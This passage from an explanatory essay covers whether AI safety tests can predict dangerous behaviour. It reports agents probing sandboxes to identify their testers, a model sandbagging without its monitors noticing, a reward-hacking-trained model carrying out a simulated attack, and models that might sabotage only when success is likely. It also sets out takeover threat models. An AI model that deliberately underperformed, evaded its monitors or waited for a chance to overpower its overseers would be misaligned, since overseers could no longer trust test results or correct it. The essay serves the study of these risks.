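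Reflection AI uses a less demanding check, comparing how often its Beam model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection thinks suspicion may be useful there, since real users try the same tricks. This check can find obviously artificial tests, but it misses any awareness that the model doesn't mention.

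Agents are harder to fool because they can explore. In an experiment described in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Agents are even harder to fool in a sandbox that imitates the internet, because they can look up almost anything and notice what is missing.

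Connecting an agent to the real internet makes a test more realistic but gives up much of the isolation. Even after its July 2026 runs, in which agents had such a connection, AISI could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they thought they were in a fictional test.

Testers do not always need this much realism. If they want to know whether a model can break into a computer, a realistic copy of that computer may be enough, even if the model knows it is a copy. The main danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. If testers want to know whether a model would choose to break in, what the model thinks is at stake matters much more.

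### Whether safe tests can inform the dangerous case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that making tests more realistic cannot remove one limit on testing. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into a period called Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period called After, when it could do so if it wanted to. Developers have to give the AI acceptable goals Before, and those goals have to hold After, when a failed test would kill everyone, including the testers.

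Testing an AI in isolation before real use has been compared to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to decide whether to make him dictator of a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making a weaker AI believe it could seize power, to see what it does, works only if the AI is easy enough to fool. A more capable AI would see real options, perhaps including weapons or escape routes it had built itself and understood in detail. Researchers might instead study a model's internal state and try to recreate the state it would be in if it could really take over. But they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory on an AI capable of taking over without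 taking the risk it was supposed to remove.

Even a theory with an excellent record can fail under new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newton's mechanics, which is very accurate at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Some testers accept a milder version of this argument. AISI acknowledged that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might miss this behavior. If models do behave this way, a safe AI and one waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same results in a test where sabotage has no realistic chance of succeeding.

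Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and others reply that weaker systems will show the relevant failures early, and that researchers can build tests to provoke them. On this view, a test only has to reveal the habits that would make a takeover likely, such as deceiving people or ignoring limits, while mistakes are still survivable. Researchers can then find out what causes those habits and check whether a change in training removes them.

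Anthropic's experiments after the 2026 incidents provide some support, because researchers produced one failure on purpose and reduced a related one without needing an AI that could overpower anyone. They trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. In another experiment, researchers gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 extra training in respecting limits. Its reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

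But provoking failures works best for the kinds that somebody has already imagined, and they built these tests after the incidents. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 might behave, because they never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

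The disagreement also depends on how quickly AI improves. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, estimated that three years of working with near-human systems before they became clearly superintelligent would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This is a personal judgement, but several years would give researchers many chances to check their predictions on stronger systems. A review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle.

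Christiano's side would gain support if researchers used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would behave, published the predictions in advance and were right, especially when the stronger models had new opportunities to do harm. It would also gain support if suppressing a model's internal signs of awareness of being tested did not change its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares would gain support if a model passed every test designed to provoke misbehaviour and then misbehaved at its first real chance to gain from it, or if fixes that had worked for several generations suddenly stopped working.

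Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no safe test can include a real chance to overpower humanity. Safe tests can still provide evidence, because a prediction can be useful before anyone has tested it under the final conditions. Its usefulness depends on how far those conditions are from the ones already tested. The X-56A's engineers could predict its flutter speed well only once the aircraft was flying close to that speed. They could judge how close they were from the airspeed, and they could fly past the limit to check the prediction. AI developers have no equivalent measure of how close a system is to being able to overpower people.
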